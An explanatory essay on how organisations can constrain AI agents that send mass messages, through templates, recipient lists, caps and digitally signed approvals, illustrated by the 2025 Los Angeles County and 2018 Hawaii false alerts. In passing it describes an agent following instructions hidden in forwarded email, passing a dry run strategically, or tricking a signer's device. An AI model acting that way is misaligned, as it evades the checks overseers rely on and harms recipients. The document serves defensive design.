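People rarely act on a warning the moment they read it. They first look out of the window, ring a relative or search for a second source, which researchers call milling. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, 1990), a review of research on how people respond to warnings, recommended that a warning cover who is sending it, what the danger is, where and when it will strike, and what people should do.

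Vague messages tend to make people spend longer looking for information before they act. In *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2016) studied how people interpret short phone alerts about an unfamiliar hazard. Participants often wanted more information before they decided what to do. Wireless Emergency Alerts were limited to 90 characters at the time. Since 2019, newer phones have been able to show 360, which leaves room for a place, a reason and an instruction.

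ShakeAlert's text gives no place or time, and it probably doesn't need to, because the danger is seconds away, the action is the same everywhere, and schools and employers hold drills for it. But the boil-water template above leaves out the sender and the reason, so a careful reader might suspect a hoax and call the company. The company can name itself in the fixed text and add a fourth slot with ten approved reasons. That makes 10,000 possible messages, but the reviewer still has only 40 values to read.

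Local detail is harder to put in a list. The message to Hunt during the Kerr County flood named a highway and the river, which a template could have included. But floodwater had already cut the road on both sides of the fire chief, and a dispatcher who knew this could have warned drivers away from that stretch. A list of permitted values could include every road in the county, though somebody would have to keep it up to date. A list of every low crossing and footbridge would soon be too long to check.

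Templates make some translations easier. For the notice with four slots, a translator has to check one text and 40 values, so 13 languages require 533 short translations, which people can finish before an emergency. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, voted to require phones to support alert templates in 13 languages besides English. Speakers of any other language still have to rely on someone else. An agent could translate the notice for them in seconds, but nobody would have checked that the translation correctly tells people to boil the water before drinking it.

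Losing tailored help matters less, because the agent can usually provide it in replies. The fixed notice can include a number to message, and the agent can then tell one parent how to prepare a baby's bottle and another where to find a collection point with a ramp. This works less well for people who need different advice immediately and may not think to ask, such as dialysis patients. A utility that knows who they are can prepare a separate template for them.

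Some events will fit none of the templates. The agent can then draft a new notice and ask a person to approve it, which takes longer but keeps the advice accurate. The company should make this process quick and tell the agent to use it whenever it is unsure that a template fits. Otherwise, an agent told to warn people as fast as possible has a reason to choose the closest template, because it can't send anything else without waiting.

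## Fixed recipient lists

A fixed recipient list limits who receives an agent's messages, while a template limits only what the agent can write. With a fixed list, the agent may write freely, but software outside the model delivers its messages only to people the company has approved in advance. The damage the agent can do then depends on how many people are on the list, whether they agreed to be there, and who can add more.

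### Five ways to limit an audience

| Limit | Who can change the audience | What the sending system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of addresses | Whoever administers the list | Every address in the message is on the list |
| List that people join | The recipients, by joining or leaving | Each recipient has a current sign-up |
| Replies only | Anyone who writes in | The address matches the message the agent is answering |
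| Daily cap | Whoever sets the number | The day's count is still below the cap |
| Geographic area | Whoever draws the area, and people who move in or out of it | The message has a valid area; mobile networks and phones do the rest |

Nylas, which provides email accounts for agents, explains how to enforce several of these limits. The agent hands each message to a small program, called a wrapper, which checks every address (including blind copies) and rejects the whole message if one of them isn't approved. Only the wrapper contacts the mail provider. This stops an agent that invents an address or obeys an instruction hidden in a forwarded email, as long as the agent can't edit the list or get the key the wrapper uses to send.

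By default the wrapper approves whole domains, and Nylas says most agents need only one or two. But a domain can include any number of people. If somebody adds gmail.com to the list because one customer uses Gmail, the agent can write to well over a billion accounts. A list of exact addresses is stricter, although a single address may be a mailing list that forwards to 5,000 staff.

An approved address can also be the wrong one for a particular message. Nylas recommends a dry run of at least 14 days, in which the wrapper records the recipients the agent chose without sending anything, and a person checks them. One wrong recipient means the agent isn't ready. At 200 messages a day, 14 clean days put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.1%, but at ten a day the bound is 2.1%. A strategic agent would pass at either volume. But the list still applies after the dry run, so the company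 isn't relying on the agent's record alone.

For replies, the wrapper takes the recipient from the message the agent is answering and ignores any address the model proposes. Nylas accepts either the sender's address or the "reply to" address, which is a weakness because whoever writes an email can put anything in the "reply to" field. An attacker could put a large mailing list there and ask the agent a question designed to produce an embarrassing answer. Replying only to the sender's address would mostly fix this.

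Nylas suggests a starting cap of 50 emails an hour and 200 a day from each mailbox. At 200 a day, an agent would need 200 days to write to 40,000 homes one at a time, and complaints would arrive long before it finished. However, Nylas's sample code counts messages, not recipients, so an email that blind-copies 1,000 approved addresses counts as one email toward the cap. A cap on a broadcasting agent therefore has to count recipients. The Amazon SES sandbox combines its cap with a list of verified addresses, which avoids the problem of strangers being approved as recipients.

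### Fifty colleagues and two million customers

Suppose one agent can email only 50 colleagues and another can email only a retailer's 2 million customers, and neither can add names to its list. If each sends everyone on its list a pointless message that takes a minute to deal with, the first wastes 50 minutes and the second wastes about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of one person's work. The second agent could also send a false recall notice to all 2 million customers without breaking any rule about recipients.

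So whether a list is fixed matters little. A rota of 50 engineers that changes every Monday is far safer than a fixed list of 2 million customers. A list keeps the gain from a betrayal small only if it is short, or if the people on it have little that an agent or an attacker would want.

A short list doesn't protect people who aren't on it. An agent that can message only 50 colleagues could still accuse another colleague of theft in a message to all 50. Ash, in *Agents of Chaos*, could have spread much of its accusation using only its existing contacts. To prevent that kind of harm, the company needs a template or a person who reads the message before it is sent.

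Consent protects recipients mainly because they can withdraw it. The company can also learn from it what they expected to receive. People who joined a list for flood warnings, for example, didn't agree to hear an agent's views on an election, but software can check only that somebody signed up. A sign-up also doesn't prove consent if anyone can enter any address in a public form, because an agent could use the form to enrol strangers. The system should therefore add people only after they confirm from their own phone or email account.

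Some people leave lists that bother them. Louis Kocurek of Kerr County told Texas Public Radio that CodeRED, the county's alert system, often frustrated him with too many alerts. Crisis24, which sells alert software, cites a 2025 study in which almost 30% of people in some states had opted out of certain wireless alerts, and frequency was among the main reasons. But Mike Brudzinski of Miami University found that people are more likely to join systems that send notifications more often, according to KLCC's *Emergency alerts may fill an information gap in rural Oregon, study says* (2026). Relevance may explain the difference, since someone who lives below a slope prone to landslides probably wants every warning.

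Someone other than the agent should control who is added to the list. This is harder when the agent also maintains customer records. A company can let the agent correct an existing customer's phone number but keep new entries off the broadcast list until a person approves them. Corrections also need a limit, because an agent that can change 40,000 phone numbers can replace the whole audience without adding any customers.

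### The evacuation warning of 9 January 2025

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning to far more people than needed it. The Kenneth Fire was threatening the western San Fernando Valley, two days after the Eaton and Palisades fires began, and the county had prepared a suitable warning for people near Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to phones across the whole county, where nearly 10 million people live, according to Members of Congress representing Los Angeles County (2025), who demanded an explanation.

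In its reply, Los Angeles County (2025) said it has divided its territory into zones in advance, using software from Genasys. Commanders at a fire name the zones in danger, and staff at the emergency operations centre select them and send the alert. The message then goes to IPAWS, the federal system that forwards alerts to mobile networks, radio and television. Before the zones existed, staff drew each alert area by hand, which the county calls subjective, slow and prone to errors.

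That afternoon the staff selected the right zones, but the polygon, which outlines where the networks should deliver an alert, never reached the IPAWS channel for phones. Congressman Robert Garcia's office blamed a failure in Genasys's software (*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire*, 2025). Genasys believes that a network disruption interrupted the upload, but it could never reproduce the error. Its software also didn't warn the county that the polygon was missing and that the alert would go to the whole county.

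Without an outline, the alert therefore went to the largest possible audience. Nylas's wrapper refuses to send to an address it doesn't recognise, and an alert system should likewise refuse to send a message that has lost its area. This matters more when an agent is sending, because the agent may not notice that the result is odd.

The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds. That should have stopped it from reaching more phones, but most had probably received it already. In local tests of Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) described in the FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023), half of respondents had received the alert less than two minutes after it reached IPAWS. The county's correction came about 20 minutes after the false alert, a long time for someone deciding whether to drive away from a fire.

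The wording made the mistake worse. The alert said that "an EVACUATION WARNING has been issued for your area", which was true in Calabasas but not in Long Beach. According to the Long Beach Post, Garcia's report recommended naming the places instead. If the text had said "Calabasas/Agoura Hills", the same delivery failure would still have sent it to 10 million people, but it would have been true and most of them could have ignored it. The alert linked to a map, but readers had to scroll down, switch on an interactive map and zoom in to find their neighbourhood.

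Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. The county attributed these "echoes" to mobile equipment coming back online after power cuts, while Garcia's later report cited overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts that stayed active too long. Officials acknowledged that the false alert had damaged trust, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, but the survey by Husker and colleagues found little sign of such damage.

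Neither a good record nor human approval would have prevented the error. The county sent dozens of other wireless alerts during the January fires without incident. The people who sent this one had chosen the right area, and the county says it knows of nothing on their screens that would have shown a problem. Genasys has since added a prompt that warns users before a county-wide alert. A stronger safeguard would be to approve a maximum audience size along with the message and have software compare it with the actual audience size at the last step before delivery. A check before the upload would have missed the error because the polygon was still correct then.

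### Who a sign-up list misses

A sign-up list reaches only the people who joined, in most places a small minority, while an area alert can also reach people whose names the sender doesn't know. In October 2019, 10.6% of the 765,000 residents of San Mateo County, California, had enrolled in its alert system, according to a grand jury report covered by Local News Matters. The share ranged from 2.2% in one city to 58.1% in another, and the report gave national averages of 12 to 16%. In El Paso and Teller Counties, Colorado, about 120,000 of 700,000 residents (17%) had enrolled, according to Crisis24. New arrivals, older people and people who don't speak English are among the least likely to join.

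Before the Camp Fire destroyed much of Paradise, California, in 2018, fewer than 40% of the town's residents had signed up for the county's alerts, according to The Markup (2024). The authorities used those alerts, loudspeakers and door-knocking to order people out, but they did not send wireless alerts, which go to every phone in the area. Harvard's Ash Center (2026) notes that the federal government had already approved the county to use IPAWS, the national system for sending such alerts.

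Some enrolment figures don't measure how many people are covered. KLCC reports that Clatsop County, Oregon, has a rate of 461% because people register several phones and email addresses. Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, has a rate of 13%. Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon emergency alert system more popular in rural areas than metro area* that those enrolled were mostly internal Portland employees. If other counties also count contacts instead of people, their coverage is lower than their figures suggest.

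Kerr County's CodeRED had 18,451 sign-ups in 2012, according to a local newspaper cited by Texas Public Radio, and officials gave no newer figure after the 2025 flood. The system also uses publicly listed phone numbers, so it can reach some people who never signed up. It can still miss residents and visitors, and many of Kocurek's neighbours had not signed up. The county was late in sending its CodeRED message. ProPublica found that it also sent no warnings over IPAWS, although the river threatened tourists and children at summer camps. Many of the children had no phones with them, so an area alert would have had to reach the camps' staff.

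A list can also lose people who did join. After a security breach took CodeRED out of service in November 2025, Kerr County relied on area alerts instead, as KSAT (2025) reported. When the service returned, the county asked everyone who had registered after 31 March 2025 to register again, including anyone who had signed up because of the July 2025 flood. By the flood of July 2026, the county was using both methods and sent 59 alerts through IPAWS and CodeRED, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026).

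Alerts sent to every phone in an area reach far more people than sign-up lists do. In the FCC's 38 local tests, 91.1% of the 518 volunteers inside the target areas received the message. A survey of more than 80,000 people after the national test of October 2023 found about the same share among adults with working mobile phones, according to The Alerting Authority's *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?*, a podcast with researchers from RAND, an American research institute. If the water company's 40,000 homes each had one phone, a sign-up list with 17% enrolment would reach 6,800 of them and an area alert about 36,400. Alerts may reach fewer people in real emergencies, because floods and fires can disable phone masts and the FCC's volunteers knew a test was coming.

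Area alerts also reach many people outside the target area. The FCC's rules allow an overshoot of a tenth of a mile for phones that can check their own location. The commission placed 56 volunteers with such phones just outside the target, and 38 of the phones displayed the alert. Across the tests, 4,768 phones outside the permitted area received the message, and half of them were more than 3.13 miles beyond its edge. An agent that selects exactly the right streets will still alert people in the next town, so its message has to make sense to them. A boil-water notice, for example, has to name the affected streets.

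In Colorado, 56 of 64 counties are allowed to send alerts through IPAWS, but some don't use it for lack of staff, time or money, according to PreventionWeb. An agent could do much of the preparation for them, but it would also gain access to the largest audience in the county, with no sign-up list to limit the damage. It therefore makes sense to keep requiring a person's approval for area alerts that fall outside a tested standing authorisation. Sign-up lists can be large too. If Los Angeles County enrolled residents at San Mateo's rate, its list would contain about a million people.

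### Second owners and strangers

A manufacturer's customer list shows who bought a heater, not necessarily who has it now. If 30% of the 100,000 heaters it sold have changed hands, a recall notice sent to the original buyers misses the current owners of 30,000 heaters, even if every message arrives. The manufacturer can ask buyers to pass the notice on, but some won't remember who took the heater.

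An agent is well suited to finding the new owners, for example by searching repair bookings and warranty claims. If it finds 5,000, a person who spends 12 seconds on each name would need almost 17 hours to check them all. The person could instead approve the rule that produced the names, such as "everyone who booked a repair for this model", and check 50 of the results in ten minutes. A few mistaken additions would do little harm, since somebody without the heater can throw the letter away. The company should be much stricter about removals, because a mistaken one could leave a family with a dangerous heater and no warning.

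A closed list prevents any outreach to new people. Nylas acknowledges that a fixed list would block a sales agent's legitimate emails, and suggests replacing the domain check with a cap, human approval and software that looks for unusual recipients. The cap alone would be weak protection, because an agent sending 200 emails a day could reach 73,000 strangers a year. How much a company using the agent loses by keeping the list depends on whether those strangers wanted to hear from it. A closed list would also have stopped the Christmas email to Rob Pike, which few people would object to.

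Sometimes people who aren't on the list urgently need the message. If contaminated water flows from one company's pipes into a neighbouring company's, the homes there won't be on the first company's list. The first company's agent could still alert the neighbouring company's control room, which knows its own customers, as long as somebody has already put the control room on the list.

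## Broadcasts signed by a named person

In a signed broadcast, the agent can propose any text and any recipients, but the sending system releases the message only after a named person signs that exact text and list of recipients. This suits events that no template or preset list anticipated, such as an unfamiliar toxin in the tap water. Every message takes a person's time, and a signature gives little protection if the signer hasn't read what they are signing.

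### What a signature adds to a click

When a manager clicks "approve", the software records that someone using the manager's login agreed to something. The record may not show which version of the text the manager saw, and an agent with access to the database might be able to create the record without the manager.

A digital signature ties the manager's approval to the exact content, and anyone can check it later. The manager has a private key, a long secret number stored on a phone or a small hardware device. The sending system has the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. The agent never holds the private key, so it can't sign anything itself, however capable it is.

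Lecture slides from a 2026 computer science course, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, set out similar steps for software agents. For the water company, they might work like this:

1. The agent prepares the whole broadcast, which consists of the text, the 40,000 addresses, a time window (say 4:10 to 4:25 a.m.) and a serial number that the system will accept only once.
2. The manager's own device displays all of this and calculates a digest, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the content.
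3. The manager reads the notice and signs the digest with the private key.
4. Just before release, the sending system calculates the digest again from what it is about to send. It checks the signature, the time and the serial number, then sends the notice and stores a receipt.

Suppose the agent notices after the manager has signed that "Thursday" should be "Friday", and changes that one word. SHA-256, a common method, produces a digest of 256 binary digits, and changing a single letter flips about half of them. The chance that an altered notice would have the same digest is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The signature no longer matches, so the system blocks the notice. The agent may well be right about the day, but the manager has to sign again.

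Adding one address to the recipient list has the same effect. Customer databases change all day, so the company should freeze a copy of the list when the agent prepares the broadcast. Otherwise the system may block an urgent notice because one customer's address has changed.

In UT Austin's slides, the system also rechecks the facts behind an approval at the last moment. The water company could add a condition to what the manager signs, such as "no newer laboratory result". If a second test came back clean between signing and release, the system would stop the notice and ask for a new decision.

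The agent must not control the manager's device, because it could then show the manager one notice and obtain a signature on another. Signing also does not prevent automation bias, since a tired manager can sign a bad notice as easily as click to approve it.

### How American alerts prove where they came from

IPAWS, the federal alert system, already authenticates the sender. The Federal Emergency Management Agency runs it, and FEMA gives access only to federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities. An applicant takes a two-hour course, obtains compatible software and signs an agreement. It then applies for permission to send particular types of alert to a particular area, and a state official has to sign that application too. (Tribes don't need the state's approval.)

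FEMA issues each authority a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to IPAWS. Under FEMA's *IPAWS Adoption Checklist* (2015), the certificate arrived by email and the password by phone, so a thief who could read the email would still lack the password. The software provider then loaded both into the alerting software. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities FAQ* (2016) told authorities not to share the certificate.

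IPAWS compares each incoming alert with the sending authority's profile. If the type and area match, the alert passes automatically to phones, radio and television, according to FEMA's Antwane Johnson in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed hearing, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025). In March 2018, 1,075 authorities could send alerts this way.

The certificate belongs to the organisation, though, and is stored in its software. IPAWS can verify that an alert came from a certain county, but not that a particular officer read it. An agent that operated the county's software could send an alert without stealing the certificate. A county that wanted signed broadcasts would have to require a personal signature before its software used the certificate.

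Credentials can also fail when people need them. During the California wildfires of October 2017, one alerting authority discovered that its recently updated access, which nobody had tested, didn't work. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* describes a later rule requiring every authority to send a monthly practice message in a closed test system.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

In 2017, after a series of North Korean missile tests, Hawaii began preparing to warn its residents of an attack. A missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive. The military would need the first five to identify the target, which left 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

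On the morning of 13 January 2018, the night supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a missile drill during the shift change. The day supervisor had heard about it only minutes earlier, assumed that the night staff would take part, and was not in the room, so the day staff did the drill unsupervised. It began with a recorded message that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill", according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony from a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) official.

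One officer mistook the recording for news of a real attack. He selected the live alert and confirmed it when the software prompted him. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

The four nationwide mobile carriers in Hawaii relayed the alert within seconds, as did most broadcasters. The system does not allow them to question an alert. Chris Leonard, who runs five radio stations on Hawaii Island, saw cars pulling off the road as his stations played the warning. Hawaii had about 1.4 million residents and 200,000 visitors at the time.

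The alert also misled people whose job was to verify it. A Navy duty officer saw it and set off the sirens at Pearl Harbor and another site without the required check with a second duty officer. Representative Colleen Hanabusa told the hearing that because the sirens had sounded, a television banner then read "PACOM confirms", referring to the US Pacific Command. The broadcast version of the alert had named the Pacific Command as its source, so the banner may have come from that wording instead. Either way, viewers saw what looked like independent confirmation of one officer's mistake.

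The agency realised the mistake almost at once but took 38 minutes to correct it on people's phones:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:12 or 8:13 | The agency cancels it, which stops further phones from receiving it but tells nobody that it was false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts the first official denial on social media |
| 8:26 | Staff call FEMA and get no answer |
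| 8:30 | Staff reach FEMA |
| 8:45 | A second alert says there is no missile |

State officials didn't need FEMA's permission to send the correction. According to Civil Beat's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), they told federal inspectors that they knew this but thought it prudent to ask which type of message to use. In the state's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, Hara (2018) puts more weight on the lack of preparation. The system had no ready-made false-alarm message, so staff had to set one up during the confusion. These explanations are compatible, since staff with a prepared message would have had little to ask FEMA about.

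The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* blamed human error and inadequate safeguards, and concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay. A personal signature alone would not have been enough, because the officer believed the attack was real and would have signed. But he was the only one who believed it, and McGinnis told the senators that a second officer's sign-off would have stopped the alert.

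Hara found that some shifts already required two people for a missile alert but others didn't, and the software couldn't enforce the rule. The officer had confused drills with real events before, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*, but could still send a statewide alert alone.

Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that within weeks the agency had required two people to sign off on every test and every live alert. The FCC recommended having more than one credentialed person check only those alerts that affect a large share of the population.

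### Whether a second signer helps

If two signers each miss 10% of bad notices, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. But the second signer may assume that the first has already checked. Let *m* be the share of bad notices that each would miss alone, and *f* the share of occasions on which the second simply follows the first. The share that gets past both is

$$M = m\,[\,f + (1-f)\,m\,]$$

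The next table applies this to the water company's notice about shutting off the supply. One notice in a thousand contains an error, which would cost £200,000. After the first signer's review, £20 of expected harm remains per notice, and the second review costs £10.

| How often the second signer follows the first | Bad notices that both miss | Value of the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | £8 |
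| Half the time | 5.5% | −£1 |
| Nine times in ten | 9.1% | −£8.20 |
| Always | 10% | −£10 |

A second signer is barely worth having for a routine notice, even at best. A second signer who follows half the time is worth £890 if an error could do a hundred times as much harm, as a false all-clear might.

The best evidence on how often a second checker follows the first comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, put 82 nurses through two-hour simulations with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who were supposed to check separately caught 77.7%. Fully independent pairs would have caught about 89%, so the real pairs did about as well as if, half the time, the second nurse had followed the first.

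Double-checking raised the catch rate from 63.2% to 82.5% among nurses with at least five years of practice, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were fully independent. Among newer nurses, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The newer nurses also caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, which the researchers call social loafing. A second signer can therefore make the first less careful, which the formula above leaves out.

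Checks on real wards are much less independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent, while in 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, but errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without having to. Perhaps they asked a colleague when something looked doubtful, but an observational study can't establish that.

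The wider evidence for double checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, which varied considerably in quality. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that the review found insufficient evidence of a benefit. They also note that nurses skip checks when they are busy or no second nurse is free, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A duty manager's assistant would be a poor second signer because they may hesitate in the same way.

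Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as comparing information from two or more different sources. By that standard, a second signer who only rereads the draft isn't checking whether it is true. Before showing the second signer the notice, the company could give them the laboratory report and the pipe map and ask which homes need warning. The software would then compare their answer with the agent's list. This takes longer, but the second signer can't copy a colleague's answer because they haven't seen it.

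Some errors, like the missing outline in the Los Angeles alert, would still get past both signers. A second signer also makes good notices more likely to be rejected. If each signer wrongly blocks 5.9% of good notices, as people in Yan's experiment did, the two together block 11.5%.

### Who answers for an automated broadcast

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. The organisation that uses it is generally responsible for what it sends. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The decision concerned one reply and doesn't bind other courts, but it would be odd if a company were responsible for its chatbot's replies but not its broadcasts.

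Liability can grow with the audience. American law lets people claim at least $500 for each non-emergency call that uses an artificial or recorded voice without their consent. A shop whose agent made 40,000 such calls could owe $20 million, whether or not a manager signed the script.

A signature therefore doesn't usually move liability from the company to the signer. Its main legal use is as evidence of which text somebody approved, when, and for whom. That evidence can hurt the company as well as help it, for example if the signed notice contained an obvious error.

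A signature matters more when the law attaches duties to it. Chief executives of American listed companies must certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. No comparable general rule seems to exist for people who sign mass messages.

Phone calls offer a closer precedent. American carriers digitally sign many calls to attest how well they know the caller. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The FCC fined the consultant $6 million. Lingo Telecom hadn't written the message, but it agreed to pay $1 million for giving the calls the highest level of attestation without properly verifying the caller's right to use the number.

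Public warnings are different again, because many American states give emergency agencies and their staff at least partial immunity from lawsuits. In Hawaii, state law makes the emergency management agency responsible for keeping its warning centre staffed and able to warn the public. Hara stressed this because many people believed the job was the governor's. The agency fired the officer who sent the alert, although the state's review also blamed managers for ignoring poor performance and starting drills without a complete plan. A signature would have made it even easier to blame him alone. A company that wants signers to take responsibility also has to give them time to read what they sign and let them refuse without harm to their careers.

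### Absent signers and stolen keys

A signature requirement fails if nobody is there to sign. Hawaii's day supervisor was out of the room, and in Kerr County the senior officials were asleep. Keeping two signers on duty at all hours takes about ten full-time staff if signing is their only job. The delay can be short. If a second officer takes one minute to review a missile alert, that uses one of the 12 to 15 minutes available to warn people.

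Deputies make it much easier to reach someone who can sign, but each one has a key that a thief could steal. As an invented example, suppose each signer answers within five minutes 90% of the time, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and absences and thefts are all independent.

| Who must sign | Chance of enough signers within five minutes | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year |
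|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Two named people | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of five people to sign is better than relying on one person in both respects. The real figures would be worse, because a flood can cut off several signers at once, and one burglar can steal several keys if they are kept in the same office. The company should spread the signers out and store the keys separately.

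A signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. Signers need to report a lost device quickly, and the sending system has to stop accepting its key at once. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint to use the device gives signers more time to report it. An agent might misuse a key without stealing it if a manager leaves the device plugged into the computer where the agent works and the device signs without requiring a button press.

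UT Austin's slides suggest a "break-glass" procedure for when nobody answers a request for approval. A person can bypass the usual approval but must prove their identity more strongly, and others review the decision afterwards. This could let one officer send an alert that normally needs two. An agent shouldn't be able to use the procedure, since somebody trying to misuse it would claim there was an emergency.

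Small authorities can also have another agency sign and send alerts for them. During Hurricane Irma in 2017, Florida's emergency managers sent alerts for counties that had no authority to use IPAWS. During Hurricane Harvey, FEMA sent alerts for two Texas counties whose staff lacked the training to send their own. Another agency's signer may be awake when a rural county's isn't, but knows less about the county's roads and rivers.

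### Corrections signed in advance

The manager who signs an alert can sign its correction at the same time. The correction would go to the same recipients, name the alert it withdraws and expire after, say, an hour. If the alert proves false, the person on duty can release the correction immediately without finding a signer. In Hawaii, the correction could have gone out about half an hour sooner, when the agency cancelled the alert.

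Letting the agent release such a correction doesn't unlock mass communication, because a person has approved that specific message. After the false alert, Hawaii's agency installed a "false alarm function" for messages sent in error, its spokesman told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) found that FEMA recommended, but still didn't require, that alerting software let users preview or cancel a message.

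A looser rule for retractions than for alarms seems natural, since a false alarm does more harm the longer it stands. But a mistaken retraction can be worse than a false alarm. If the missile had been real, a message calling it a false alarm would have brought people out of shelter minutes before it hit. Let *a* be the harm of leaving a false alarm in place and *b* the harm of withdrawing a true one. An official who puts the chance that the alarm is false at *q* should withdraw it only if

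$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If withdrawing a true alarm is a hundred times as harmful as leaving a false one in place, the official needs to be more than 99% sure the alarm is false before withdrawing it. Hawaii's staff could be that sure because they knew how the mistake had happened. An agent can't be that sure merely because it sees no confirmation of an attack, and an attacker would have good reason to trick it into cancelling a genuine warning.

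The rule can be looser when the sender knows the message was a mistake, such as a drill sent as a real alert or a notice sent to the wrong town. One signer, or a correction signed in advance, would then be enough even if the alarm needed two. An announcement that a real danger has passed should need at least as many signatures as the warning did. For doubtful cases, the manager could also sign a holding message in advance that says officials are checking the alert and asks people to stay sheltered until they hear more. This would keep people in shelter a few minutes longer after a false alert, but nobody would leave too early during a real one.
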